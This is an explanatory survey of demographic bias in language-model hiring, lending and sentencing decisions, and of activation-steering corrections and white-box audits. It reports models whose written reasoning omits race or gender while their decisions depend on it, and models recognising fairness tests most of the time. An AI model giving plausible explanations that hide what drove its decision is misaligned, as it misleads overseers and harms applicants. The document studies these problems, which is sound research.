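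Asking the models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Across all these settings, the gaps reached 12 points. They consistently favoured Black over White candidates and women over men, and the gender gaps were generally smaller.

The number of close decisions may partly explain this. In the simple setting, the four open models accepted between 86% and 95% of candidates. If a model accepts 95% of candidates from two equally large groups, their acceptance rates can't differ by more than ten points, and a slight preference will seldom change its answer. With Meta's details, Mistral accepted only 40%, so a preference could change more of its decisions. A fair result when most candidates are accepted is therefore weak evidence that a model would be fair when hiring for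 a selective employer.

Karvonen and Marks also suspected that the text from Meta's careers page might be causing the bias, because it mentions people from all backgrounds. They deleted every phrase about diversity, but the bias stayed about the same size. It also appeared when they used details from General Motors and the data company Palantir.

### Written reasoning that leaves out race and gender

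A recruiter may not catch such bias by reading the model's explanations. Karvonen and Marks examined explanations from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in settings with statistically significant gaps. They searched by keyword and also had GPT-4o read the explanations, and found none that mentioned race or gender.

In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained to reason at length before answering, chose Black candidates and women for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often than White candidates and men. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the name and pronouns, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender. One candidate had about 20 years of IT experience, mostly in the military. The model criticized the résumé's format under both names it was given. For "Tamika Williams", it wrote that the core skills were transferable and recommended an interview.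 For "Todd Baker", it rejected the candidate, citing the outdated format and a lack of experience at modern technology companies.

Some of the 63 reversals may be due to chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, but chance alone would not favour one group by ten points. The explanation for each candidate was plausible on its own, so the problem is visible only when the candidates are compared.

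*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reused the résumés in an automated search covering seven models. A language model proposes attributes that might matter and writes two versions of each application, with and without the attribute. The program then counts how often the decision flips in each direction. An attribute qualifies as an unmentioned bias if it has a statistically significant effect and the tested model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the flipped cases.

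In hiring, five of the seven models had an unmentioned bias towards women, and five had an unmentioned bias towards candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black Americans. The effects were 3 to 5 points, smaller than Karvonen and Marks had found, perhaps because every model reasoned before answering. The method also found that QwQ-32B favoured Spanish speakers, although the job description listed no language requirement. On loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

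Language models sometimes mention race and gender in their reasoning, although they never did in the earlier study. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast often commented on an applicant's probable race. For one racial attribute, it did so in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Other models also cited race or gender so often that the program excluded some effects from its list. The language model that checked for these citations sometimes counted a passing mention as a reason, so the program may have excluded too many effects. Reading the reasoning can therefore expose bias in some models, but reasoning that doesn't mention race or gender is weak evidence that the decision was unbiased.

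### Moving activations to a midpoint

Karvonen and Marks's correction, affine concept editing, changes the activations so that they no longer lean towards either group. They first ran each model on Tamkin and colleagues' invented decisions and recorded the activations $h(x)$ at every layer. For race, they averaged the activations for prompts about White people and those about Black people. If $X_+$ and $X_-$ are the two sets of prompts, the averages at a given layer are

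$$r_+ = \text{mean}_{x \in X_+} h(x), \qquad r_- = \text{mean}_{x \in X_-} h(x)$$

The next step is to subtract one average from the other and divide each entry by its standard deviation, so that units whose activations vary widely for other reasons do not dominate. Rescaling the result to length 1 gives the direction $u$:

$$d = \frac{r_+ - r_-}{\sigma + \epsilon}, \qquad u = \frac{d}{\|d\|}$$

where $\sigma$ is the list of standard deviations, the division is entry by entry, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The midpoint $b$ is halfway between the two groups' average positions along this direction:

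$$b = \frac{(r_+ \cdot u) + (r_- \cdot u)}{2}$$

While the model reads a résumé, the edit takes each list of activations $v$ and moves it along $u$ until its position equals the midpoint:

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

Suppose the activations have only two entries, the groups' averages are (3, 5) and (1, 5), and both entries have the same standard deviation. The race direction is then (1, 0), the groups' positions along it are 3 and 1, and the midpoint is 2. The edit moves an applicant at (2.8, 7) by −0.8 along this direction, to (2, 7), and an applicant at (1.3, 4) by +0.7, to (2, 4). Both applicants now have the same position along the race direction, and their second entries, which might represent experience, are unchanged.

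Deleting the component would have set the position to zero, which is well outside the range of either group. For the first applicant, this would have been a shift of −2.8. In preliminary trials, deletion worked for Gemma-2 and Mistral but stopped the Gemma-3 models from giving valid answers. Dividing by the standard deviations also reduced the damage to Gemma-3.

The researchers computed a second direction, for gender, and applied both shifts at every layer and every word position, whereas Nguyen and Tan had edited one layer at the last position only. Editing throughout makes it harder for the model to infer race or gender again from the name, which is still in the prompt.

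The edit lacks LEACE's guarantee against linear probes, because dividing by the standard deviations can turn $u$ away from the difference between the averages. If the averages differ by (2, 2) and the second entry's standard deviation is four times the first's, $u$ is about (0.97, 0.24). After the edit, the averages still differ by (−0.35, 1.41), which a probe could use. Finding out whether the model itself uses this difference requires testing its decisions.

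### Results and side effects

After the edit, the remaining gap was below 2.5 points for all four open models in every realistic setting, and usually below one point. The directions came from short invented scenarios but also worked on prompts with real résumés and company details, which is better evidence of transfer than Nguyen and Tan obtained.

A further test used colleges instead of names. The researchers removed identifying details from the résumés and added membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The race edit, built without any information about colleges, removed most of this gap too. This suggests that much of the effect came from race, although the colleges also differ in prestige and academic focus.

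The next table shows how much the edit lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and how it changed the share of candidates they accepted.

| Model | Change in MMLU score, points | Accepted, simple prompt, before / after | Accepted, realistic prompt, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.10 | 86.9% / 85.5% | 39.7% / 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | −0.48 | 95.2% / 94.9% | 79.6% / 79.3% |
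| Gemma-3 27B | −1.11 | 92.8% / 94.6% | 83.1% / 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −3.71 | 85.6% / 84.9% | 53.5% / 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the last column mainly to bias correction. That can't fully explain the 13.5-point rise in Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate. Even with separate gaps of 12 points for race and for gender, raising everyone to the level of the most favoured group would add only about 12 points to the average. The edit probably also made this model more lenient. An employer could compensate with a stricter threshold, but would have to measure the change first.

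Sun and colleagues found that a model can stereotype more when it represents race less, but when Karvonen and Marks weakened the model's representation of race, no large bias against Black candidates appeared. One possible reason is that the edit weakens the signal behind both the old stereotype and anything the model learned to counteract it, whereas in Sun and colleagues' ambiguous prompts the stereotype remained and only the caution was missing.

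### Other steering corrections

Most other corrections of this kind add a fixed vector to the activations instead of moving them to a midpoint. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) made eight vectors for Mistral 7B, one for each of eight kinds of bias, such as age or race. For each vector, they took 300 questions from BBQ, the set of questions about social groups, and paired a stereotyped answer with a less stereotyped one. They then found the direction along which the differences between the paired activations were largest. Adding the vectors at a middle layer raised accuracy on new BBQ questions by 12.8% on average, compared with 8.9% for an instruction to be fair and 6.2% for further training on the same data. The gains were 8.3% on a second test and only 1% on a third. At the strength that worked best on BBQ, the vectors lowered the MMLU score by 3.8%.

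*FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses a trained probe to detect activations that lead to a stereotyped answer. If the probe's estimated chance of an unbiased answer is below 50%, the program adds a vector, the average difference between unbiased and biased activations, at one middle layer. Otherwise the model runs normally, which limits the side effects. Accuracy on BBQ rose from 71% to 90% for Llama 3 8B and from 62% to 73% for Mistral 7B, but the probe's training data also came from BBQ. On a separate test of whether models assign higher probability to stereotyped sentences than to alternatives, the preference fell by only 0.4 to 1.5 points in the six models tested.

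In half of the BBQ questions, the right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. A vector that makes a model more likely to choose "can't answer" will therefore score well, but a recruiter needs a yes or a no. FairSteer's trigger also depends on recognising a biased answer, which is harder in hiring because neither "interview" nor "reject" is biased on its own. Affine editing avoids this problem by treating every applicant the same way.

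*DSO* (2025) also uses steering, but trains it to make decisions fairer without first computing a difference between groups' averages. This trains directly for the intended result, but it requires a measure of fairness, which may not match the one an employer needs.

### Which groups the models favour

In Nguyen and Tan's study, Gemma favoured White applicants over Black ones, while the models in Karvonen and Marks's study favoured Black applicants over White ones. Other findings are also mixed on the direction of the bias, although many studies find an advantage for women and for racial minorities.

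Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, ran a matched-pair test using résumés and interview transcripts from 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, and asked eight models to rate them from 1 to 5. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. GPT-3.5 still showed this pattern when the researchers told it to follow anti-discrimination law, and when they replaced the racially diverse school district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

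They suggested that the last stage of training, which suppresses openly discriminatory answers, "may also leave traces of bias". Wharton, the business school where one of the researchers works, described a later version of the study with 11 models and suggested that this training may have overcorrected. Tamkin and colleagues had made a similar guess about Claude 2.0.

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, compared ten base models with versions of the same models after further training. Across all the further-trained models in the study, women were selected at a 13% higher rate than otherwise identical men, Black candidates at an 8% higher rate than White ones, and disabled candidates at a 6% lower rate than non-disabled ones. In the ten pairs, further training increased the advantages for women and Black candidates by about 400%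 and the disadvantage for disabled candidates by 152%.

These percentages exaggerate the effect of training. The base models hardly responded to anything in the profiles, and further training also raised the weight of every qualification by 235% to 352%. Much of the increase in bias may come from models learning to respond more to profiles in general. The advantages for women and Black candidates still grew somewhat faster than the weights on qualifications, which is consistent with overcorrection.

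That explanation fits disability less well, because training made disabled candidates' disadvantage worse. Wang, Shen and Thaler point to the training examples for Olmo 3, a model whose developer publishes its data. Among the safety examples, those advocating equality for disabled people were 34% rarer than those advocating it for women and 40% rarer than those about race. Further training shifted the model's later layers towards hiring women and Black candidates and away from hiring disabled ones. This supports the idea that models favour the groups for which their training examples most often advocate equality, but the data come from one model family, and the researchers did not retrain a model on different examples.

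In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released up to April 2026 on about 24,000 pairs of applications each. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured White over Black names by 2.1 points and men over women by 1.9. None of the later models significantly favoured White candidates or men. Among them, the largest gap in favour of Black names was 3.0 points and the largest in favour of women was 5.8, while GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap on either. The prompts did not include company culture, a top-10% rule or an instruction against bias, so these smaller gaps don't contradict Karvonen and Marks's figure of 12 points.

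Gao and colleagues interpret the pattern as a reversal between model generations, followed by progress towards neutrality. However, their older generation is a single model, and Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 rated women and minorities higher. The direction of the bias evidently depends on the task as well as the model's age.

The direction of the bias can differ between two questions about the same candidate. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man with the same résumé, and rated her as more qualified, yet recommended lower pay for her. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés while acting as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. The male versions got estimates 1% to 2.8% higher in all ten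 combinations of model and role. Some of the gap came from adjectives, such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. With identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert.

Race and sex can also interact. According to *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), an earlier audit of over 360,000 résumés found lower scores for Black men and higher scores for Black women. An average over all Black candidates would partly hide this difference. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on résumés without names and found that they favoured men whose languages and hobbies suggested a Chinese or Caucasian background over women who seemed to be Malay or Indian. An employer therefore can't correct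 the bias by adding a few points to one group's scores, since the right adjustment might differ for every model and question. Users of the affine edit don't need to know the direction of the bias beforehand.

### Limits of the correction

Karvonen and Marks tested two races and two sexes. They did not examine age, disability or pregnancy, and an edit along the race and gender directions would not necessarily affect the penalty for disabled candidates. All the résumés came from information technology, the prompts generally lacked a detailed job description, and nobody was hired. The study also did not measure whether the edited models chose better candidates. MMLU tests general knowledge, and a model could keep its score while becoming worse at judging experience.

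Matched pairs that differ only in a name or a college also can't show whether the edit reduces bias from other proxies, such as career breaks. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) found that steering vectors learned on one task significantly reduced racial bias in seven of eight combinations of vector and data set. They mainly reduced the direct effect of race, and had much less influence on effects that ran through features correlated with race. The vectors that reduced bias the most also reduced accuracy the most. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) studied systems that recommend products or content, and found that steering compressed the gender direction but that this direction was "not the sole driver" of the differences in output.

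Bias may also affect hiring decisions through a model's impression of a candidate's competence. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) used a modified version of Karvonen and Marks's hiring task and found a direction for expertise. Pushing Llama 3 8B towards the "novice" end of this direction cut its hiring rate from 95% to 41%. Some bias could remain if race or sex shifts the impression of competence before an edit takes effect, or through traces that the edit misses.

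The replications on newer models tested for the bias but did not test the affine edit. The edit requires access to a model's activations, so Karvonen and Marks could apply it only to the four open models and not to GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini. An employer that uses one of those three through its developer's interface would have to rely on the developer to make the edit. Whether employment law allows the edit is a separate question.

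## Audits that look behind fair outputs, 2024 to 2026

Karvonen and Marks edited models that visibly favoured some applicants over others. A model that treats matched applicants equally is harder to judge, because it may not use race or sex, or the test may have left out the inputs that would expose a bias. In 2026, two groups of researchers tried to distinguish these possibilities by steering models along a racial or gender direction and recording whether their decisions changed. The decisions changed in several models that had looked fair or nearly fair in ordinary tests. It is much less certain that these models use race when nobody is steering them.

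### The argument for white-box access

Casper and colleagues compare a black-box audit to judging software without reading or modifying its code. The auditor can't examine the system's parts separately. If the developer has put a filter around the model, for example, a harmless answer may come from the filter while the model itself remains biased. Black-box audits also give little help in fixing a model. The main remedy they allow is training it on the cases it got wrong, which may correct those cases without removing the cause.

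White-box access also makes it easier to search for failures. An auditor with gradients can calculate which small change to an input would alter the decision most, instead of guessing. This works well for images because pixels can be changed slightly. Words can't, but a language model's activations can, so Casper and colleagues recommend altering those directly. Some failures are easier to find this way, and a model that withstands such changes offers stronger assurance. Casper and colleagues call the technique an active area of research, and their evidence that robustness to altered activations carries over to altered inputs comes from vision models.

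The usual reason for keeping weights private is that a leak could give away trade secrets or let others misuse the model. Some developers have also argued that auditors don't need access. While lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated.

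Casper and colleagues propose reducing the risk of leaks with safeguards from other industries. An auditor could run programs on the developer's servers and receive the results without copying the weights, perhaps after practising on a mock version of the model. Auditors could also work in a secure room at the company, much as International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit nuclear sites. Contracts and independence rules could bind them as they bind financial auditors. The researchers argue that auditors might then pose no more risk than the developer's own employees, whom competitors regularly try to hire. But they admit that nobody has yet designed remote access that is both secure and flexible enough for a thorough audit. Some results, such as the products of weights and activations, could let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

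Black-box tests have improved since 2024. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The applications differed only in the name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

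The models may have treated people equally because they recognised the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed them four identical applications under four names and later asked what the request had been for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They also ranked the four candidates equally every time. The researchers therefore disguised other tests by mixing candidates of different quality. The models volunteered that these were fairness tests only 2% of the time, and still showed no significant bias. For hiring, a larger set of disguised tests ruled out an average penalty for Black names of more than about 0.05 places in a ranking of four. By comparison, being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places. Recognition therefore probably doesn't explain the equal treatment in hiring, although the results for lending and triage were less precise.

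Names are a weak signal of race, and a model that ignores them may still respond to dialect or neighbourhood. A steering audit tries to test how the model responds to the concept of race itself, regardless of how an application conveys it.

### Steering a model from one end of a concept to the other

Casper and colleagues did not set out a procedure for such an audit. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, provide one with six steps:

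1. Describe the setting, such as a bank that uses a language model to label loan applicants as good or bad risks.
2. State what the model should and shouldn't depend on. Here, its answers should not depend on gender.
3. Write test prompts that fit the setting, leaving out explicit mentions of gender.
4. Find a vector that represents gender in the model's activations.
5. Steer the model along this vector on every test prompt and record its answers.
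6. Calculate the average sensitivity and compare it with a limit.

For the fourth step they use a method from Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025), in *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*. The auditor shows the model sentences about people and asks which gender each one describes. The disparity score of a sentence $x$ is the difference between the probabilities of the two answers:

$$s_x = P_x(\text{female}) - P_x(\text{male})$$

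Sentences that score above 0.05 go into a female set, those below −0.05 go into a male set, and the rest count as neutral. The labels therefore come from the model's own answers, and nobody has to annotate the sentences. If $h_x$ is the activation at the end of a sentence and $\bar{h}_o$ is the average over neutral sentences, the female vector is

$$v_F = \frac{\sum_{x \in F} s_x\,(h_x - \bar{h}_o)}{\sum_{x \in F} s_x}$$

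Sentences that the model scores as strongly female count for more in this average, and subtracting $\bar{h}_o$ removes what all the sentences have in common. The auditor calculates a male vector in the same way, rescales both vectors to length 1 and subtracts the male one from the female one to get a candidate direction for each layer. The auditor keeps the layer whose direction best separates a second set of sentences by the sign of their disparity scores, giving more weight to errors on strongly gendered sentences.

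In eight open models, positions along the chosen direction correlated with the disparity scores at 0.85 to 0.98. The simpler method of subtracting one group's average from the other's gave correlations of 0.69 to 0.96.

The fifth step first moves each input to a neutral position, as Karvonen and Marks's edit did, and then pushes it towards one end of the concept or the other:

$$h' = h - \rho\,\hat{v} + \lambda k\,\hat{v}, \qquad \rho = (h - \bar{h}_o)\cdot\hat{v}$$

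Here $\hat{v}$ is the gender direction with length 1, and $\rho$ is the input's original position along it. Subtracting $\rho\,\hat{v}$ removes any gender signal the application already carried in this direction. The auditor then varies $\lambda$ from −1 (male) to 1 (female) in steps of 0.2. The constant $k$, which sets the size of each step, is the distance between clearly male and clearly female sentences along the direction, divided by the difference in their disparity scores. With this scaling, $\lambda = 1$ should correspond to a sentence that the model rates as certain to describe a woman.

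The sixth step fits a straight line to the answers and takes its slope as the sensitivity. In this invented example, the auditor uses only five values of $\lambda$ and records the probability that the model labels an applicant a bad risk:

| $\lambda$ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "bad" | 40% | 37% | 36% | 33% | 30% |

Because the values of $\lambda$ average zero, the slope of the best-fitting line is

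$$\frac{\sum \lambda y}{\sum \lambda^2} = \frac{-40 - 18.5 + 0 + 16.5 + 30}{1 + 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 + 1} = \frac{-12}{2.5} = -4.8$$

Each unit of steering towards "female" lowers the predicted risk by 4.8 percentage points. The male and female ends are two units apart, so the predicted risk falls by 9.6 points from the male end to the female end. If the auditor had set a limit of 1 point per unit, the model would fail.

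The slope estimates the same quantity as the derivative used with concept activation vectors, but over a wide range instead of a tiny step. It can miss a response that isn't a straight line. If the probability of "bad" rose from 33% at the neutral position to 36% at both ends, the slope would be zero even though the model had responded. An auditor should plot the answers as well as report the slope.

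### Results in four kinds of decision

Cyberey and colleagues applied the audit to simulated court cases, credit scoring, university admissions and medical exam questions. They tested three general models with 7 or 8 billion weights, from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families, and some models adapted to law, finance or medicine. They found the race vector using texts in African American English and mainstream English. They compared the audit with black-box tests that changed the applicant's gender, race, name or dialect in the prompt.

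For admissions and medicine, both methods showed little bias, with gaps of less than one point in most models. This is some evidence that steering doesn't find bias everywhere. In credit scoring, Llama 3.1 labelled men bad risks 0.7 points more often than women in the black-box test, while the slope under steering was 5.1 points in the same direction.

The black-box and steering results differed most for Saul-7B, a model trained on legal documents. In the court task, which uses the same kind of imaginary trial as Hofmann and colleagues' study of dialect prejudice, Saul convicted speakers of African American English 2.9 points more often than speakers of mainstream English in the black-box test. Each unit of steering towards "Black" raised its conviction rate by about 20 points.

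These two figures are on different scales. The black-box gap compares two groups of real sentences, while the slope measures the effect of one unit of steering out of a range of two. The slope also depends heavily on how the auditor finds the vector. Saul's slope fell to less than a quarter of its original size with a second race vector, which came from texts in which people wrote as themselves or as someone of another race. Cyberey and colleagues think this is because the two vectors came from different layers and had different scales. The table gives conviction results in percentage points, where a positive number means more convictions for Black defendants.

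| Model | Black-box, by dialect | Black-box, race stated | Steering, dialect vector | Steering, identity vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.4 | −14.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.3 | −7.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.9 | −6.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Saul-7B | 2.9 | −14.7 | 19.7 | 4.6 |

When the black-box prompt stated the defendant's race instead of implying it through dialect, Saul's result changed from a small bias against Black defendants to a large one in their favour. For death sentences, the gap changed sign in all four models, although most of these gaps were below one point. The steering results had the same sign with either vector. Cyberey and colleagues conclude that steering is the more reliable method.

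Both black-box results could be right, however. Hofmann and colleagues had already found that models respond differently to an open mention of race and to dialect, and fairness training could lead a model to treat a defendant labelled "Black" leniently. A method that reports one number for "race" may look more consistent because it averages over this difference. It also doesn't explain why steering implied more convictions for Black defendants in three models that convicted speakers of African American English slightly less often. Those models may respond to something in the vector that the real sentences don't change much.

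### Equal mortgage approvals and unequal activations

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) studied a model whose decisions showed no measurable racial gap. Both work at the Bank of England, but the study is a preliminary draft and gives their own views. It mostly concerns Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google with 48 layers.

The researchers wrote 1,500 matched pairs of mortgage applications. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, loan, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with White Americans. The model, which had to approve or deny each application, approved 27.27% of those with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, 12 favouring the White name and 10 the Black name, a split consistent with chance. Approval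 rates rose with credit scores, so the model was not answering at random.

The researchers then measured the average difference between the activations for Black and White names at the last word of the prompt:

$$\mu_l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_{l,i}^{\text{Black}} - h_{l,i}^{\text{White}}\right)$$

where $l$ is the layer and $i$ the pair. The length of $\mu_l$ grew from almost nothing in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as the model amplifying race internally and suppressing it just before the answer. But the activations themselves change in size from layer to layer. The racial difference was about 1% of their size at layer 24, where it began to grow, and still about 1% at layer 46, where it peaked. Much of the growth between those layers may therefore be growth in the activations generally.

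To test whether the difference could affect decisions, they added a multiple of it to the activations:

$$h_l' = h_l \pm \alpha\,\mu_l$$

Tripathy and Buckmann used 100 new pairs and values of $\alpha$ from 5 to 40. At the highest strength, in layers 18 to 24, moving White applicants towards the Black average turned almost all of their 32 approvals into denials. Moving rejected Black applicants towards the White average produced few approvals. They regard this as a hidden bias that works in one direction.

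The starting decisions may explain part of this asymmetry. Gemma rejected more than two-thirds of the applicants, and many of those rejected may have had such poor credit that no modest change would have led to approval. Comparing approved White applicants with approved Black ones avoids this problem, and the researchers describe the effect as much weaker in the reverse direction there too. But one would also expect this if adding the vector simply pushes the model towards "deny" and subtracting it pushes the model towards "approve", whatever the reason.

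Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B also approved applicants with Black and White names at similar rates, with a racial difference that grew through the layers, but they responded differently to steering. In Qwen, steering worked best in later layers and most affected applicants with Black names, the opposite of Gemma. In Llama, steering did not reliably flip decisions. At the layers where it had an effect, the combined probability of the two permitted answers fell below one half, which suggests that the model was no longer following the instructions.

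The researchers also used sparse autoencoders at four of Gemma's layers to look for features whose strength differed between the two sets of names. None of the features that differed most had an obvious connection with race. The researchers suggest that the model may represent race across many features, or that a dictionary of about 16,000 features was too small. Since sparse autoencoders don't reconstruct activations perfectly, they could also miss a difference of only 1%.

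Tripathy and Buckmann report that people with control of the model could undo its equal treatment of applicants.

### Whether steering shows what the model normally does

A model can respond to steering along a race direction without using race in ordinary decisions. Suppose all real applicants have positions between −1 and 1 along the direction. One unit in a later layer activates only when the position is above 10, and it then pushes the decision towards denial. No real application activates this unit, but an auditor who adds 40 to an applicant's position does, and this turns an approval into a denial.

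Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such cases "pernicious". They show that several common techniques, including adding average differences, move activations outside their usual range. Even combining parts of the activations from two real inputs can do this. If all natural activations lie inside a circle of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible, but taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which lies outside. Leaving the usual range can also be harmless if later layers ignore the change. Grant and colleagues stress that their results don't make every steering experiment wrong.

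The mortgage study used very strong steering. At $\alpha = 40$, the researchers added 40 times the average racial difference, or about 40% of the size of the activations. Even their weakest steering added five times the average difference. If a vector 40% as large as the activations is added at right angles to them, the cosine between the original and steered activations is 0.93. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of another decision by a Gemma 3 model, 95% of natural pairs had a cosine of at least 0.997, and the experimenters checked that their changes stayed within the natural range. They also made equally large changes at a neighbouring word and found a very different effect on the answer. The two studies used different prompts, so the comparison is rough.

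The steered activations were not necessarily abnormal, because applicants may vary along the race direction for reasons other than race, such as their credit scores. But if they do, the direction would overlap with creditworthiness, and steering along it could change decisions even if the model doesn't use race.

Strong steering can also exaggerate a real but tiny effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores approval 2 points higher than denial, and that steering by 40 times the racial difference just cancels this lead. If the effect is proportional, the ordinary racial difference changes the lead by 2 / 40 = 0.05, which would alter only the closest decisions. Such a model would approve Black and White applicants at nearly the same rate and reverse its decisions under steering, even if it had no mechanism to suppress race.

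The placebo test doesn't rule out these explanations. Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the steering with vectors from pairs of names of the same race, and these flipped far fewer decisions. But the placebo vectors were much shorter, and the researchers report no test with the placebo vectors scaled to the racial vector's length. If a placebo vector were a fifth as long, multiplying both vectors by 40 would push the activations five times as far in the racial test. The placebo results show that the model represents a difference between Black and White names beyond the ordinary differences between names, but not that the racial direction influences decisions more than another direction of the same length.

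The same problem affects another experiment, in which the researchers took the racial difference from late layers and added it at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 reversed every approval at $\alpha = 10$, and they concluded that the late difference is signal rather than noise. But that vector is much longer than layer 24's own, so adding it at the same $\alpha$ changes the activations more.

The 2026 audit by Cyberey and colleagues has a milder version of the problem. With their scale, steering stays close to the range of natural sentences only if the model is nearly certain about the most female and most male ones. Suppose the positions of clearly gendered sentences are 6 apart, but the sentences' disparity scores run only from −0.25 to 0.25. Then $k$ is 6 / 0.5 = 12, and moving $\lambda$ from −1 to 1 covers 24, four times the natural spread. Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge that the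 sentences they used to set the scale may not represent the applications in an audit.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, give controls that would address much of this. They express steering strength as a share of the activations' size, choose the layer and strength on one set of concepts and test them on another, and require that random directions of the same strength fail to produce the effect. They steered 17 models towards concepts such as "Paris", and the effect was still significant under these controls at every model size they tested. The effect grew with strength up to a point, then shrank as stronger steering degraded the output. A forced choice between "approve" and "deny" could hide such damage, because a disrupted model still has to give one of the two answers.

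### How often steering succeeds by an unnatural route

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested how often interventions depend on routes that a model doesn't normally use. They gave four models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5-7B, extra hidden units set to stay inactive on every test prompt. They then edited each model's activations to change its output, for example from "he" to "she" after "The king from Paris said that". Finally, they turned the extra units off again to see which of these output changes had depended on them.

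They trained distributed alignment search, the method Nguyen and Tan had used to look for a race subspace, on a model with hidden units, and the direction it found usually relied on those units. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of its successes came mainly from the hidden units, except when every neuron stayed within its normal range. Measuring the distance between the changed activations and natural ones didn't identify these false successes, because they tended to be closer to natural activations than the genuine successes were. Keeping the steering small would therefore not be enough to prevent them.

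The results were much more reassuring in unmodified models, where at most 0.8% of the successes of standard interventions relied on neurons working outside their normal range. This is the best evidence against dismissing steering altogether, but it comes from simple questions about grammar and pronouns, and Liu and Chen multiplied the average differences they added by at most 5. Their check caught 80% to 94% of false successes when the planted route pushed neurons outside their normal range, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

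### The researchers' replies and a deciding experiment

Cyberey and colleagues tested whether ordinary inputs could produce the gender bias that steering had suggested. They added first names to 1,000 credit profiles that didn't state a gender, and used US birth records to grade the names from almost always male to almost always female. Llama 3.1 labelled profiles with the most male names as bad risks 4.3 points more often than those with the most female names. The gap had been 0.7 points in the earlier test, where gender was explicit, and steering had given a slope of 5.1. For a finance model based on Llama 3, the results with explicit gender suggested a bias against women, but the results with names and with steering suggested a bias against men.

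This is the strongest reply in either study, because the test with names didn't alter the model's activations. It shows that steering can point an auditor towards a bias that a simple black-box test misses. It doesn't confirm the size of the effect, since a slope of 5.1 implies a difference of about 10 points between the two ends of the range, more than twice the difference that the most gendered names produced. The researchers did no similar check on Saul's racial result.

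They also tested whether steering disturbed the rest of the decision. For each input, such as credit history, they calculated the share of the variation in the model's answers that the input explains by itself:

$$S_i = \frac{\text{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x_i]\right)}{\text{Var}(y)}$$

For the most important inputs to credit scoring, steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07. The steered model therefore still based its decisions on the same financial facts. However, a steered model could pass this test and still reach its decision in an unusual way, and the test doesn't compare the gender vector with random vectors.

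In reply, Tripathy and Buckmann cite the placebo vectors, the steering between layers and the partial replication in Qwen. They also claim less than the objection assumes. They accept that Gemma doesn't use race in its ordinary mortgage decisions, but argue that the remaining racial information is a risk because something could trigger it later. Liu and Chen agree that unnatural activations may be acceptable evidence for a claim about what could control a model. But the risk then depends on who can change the model or its instructions, which is as much a security question as a fairness one.

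The two researchers suggest that regulators could require developers to show that adding a racial vector doesn't systematically change decisions. Such a rule would need to limit the vector's size, since a large enough vector might disrupt any model. It would also need random vectors for comparison.

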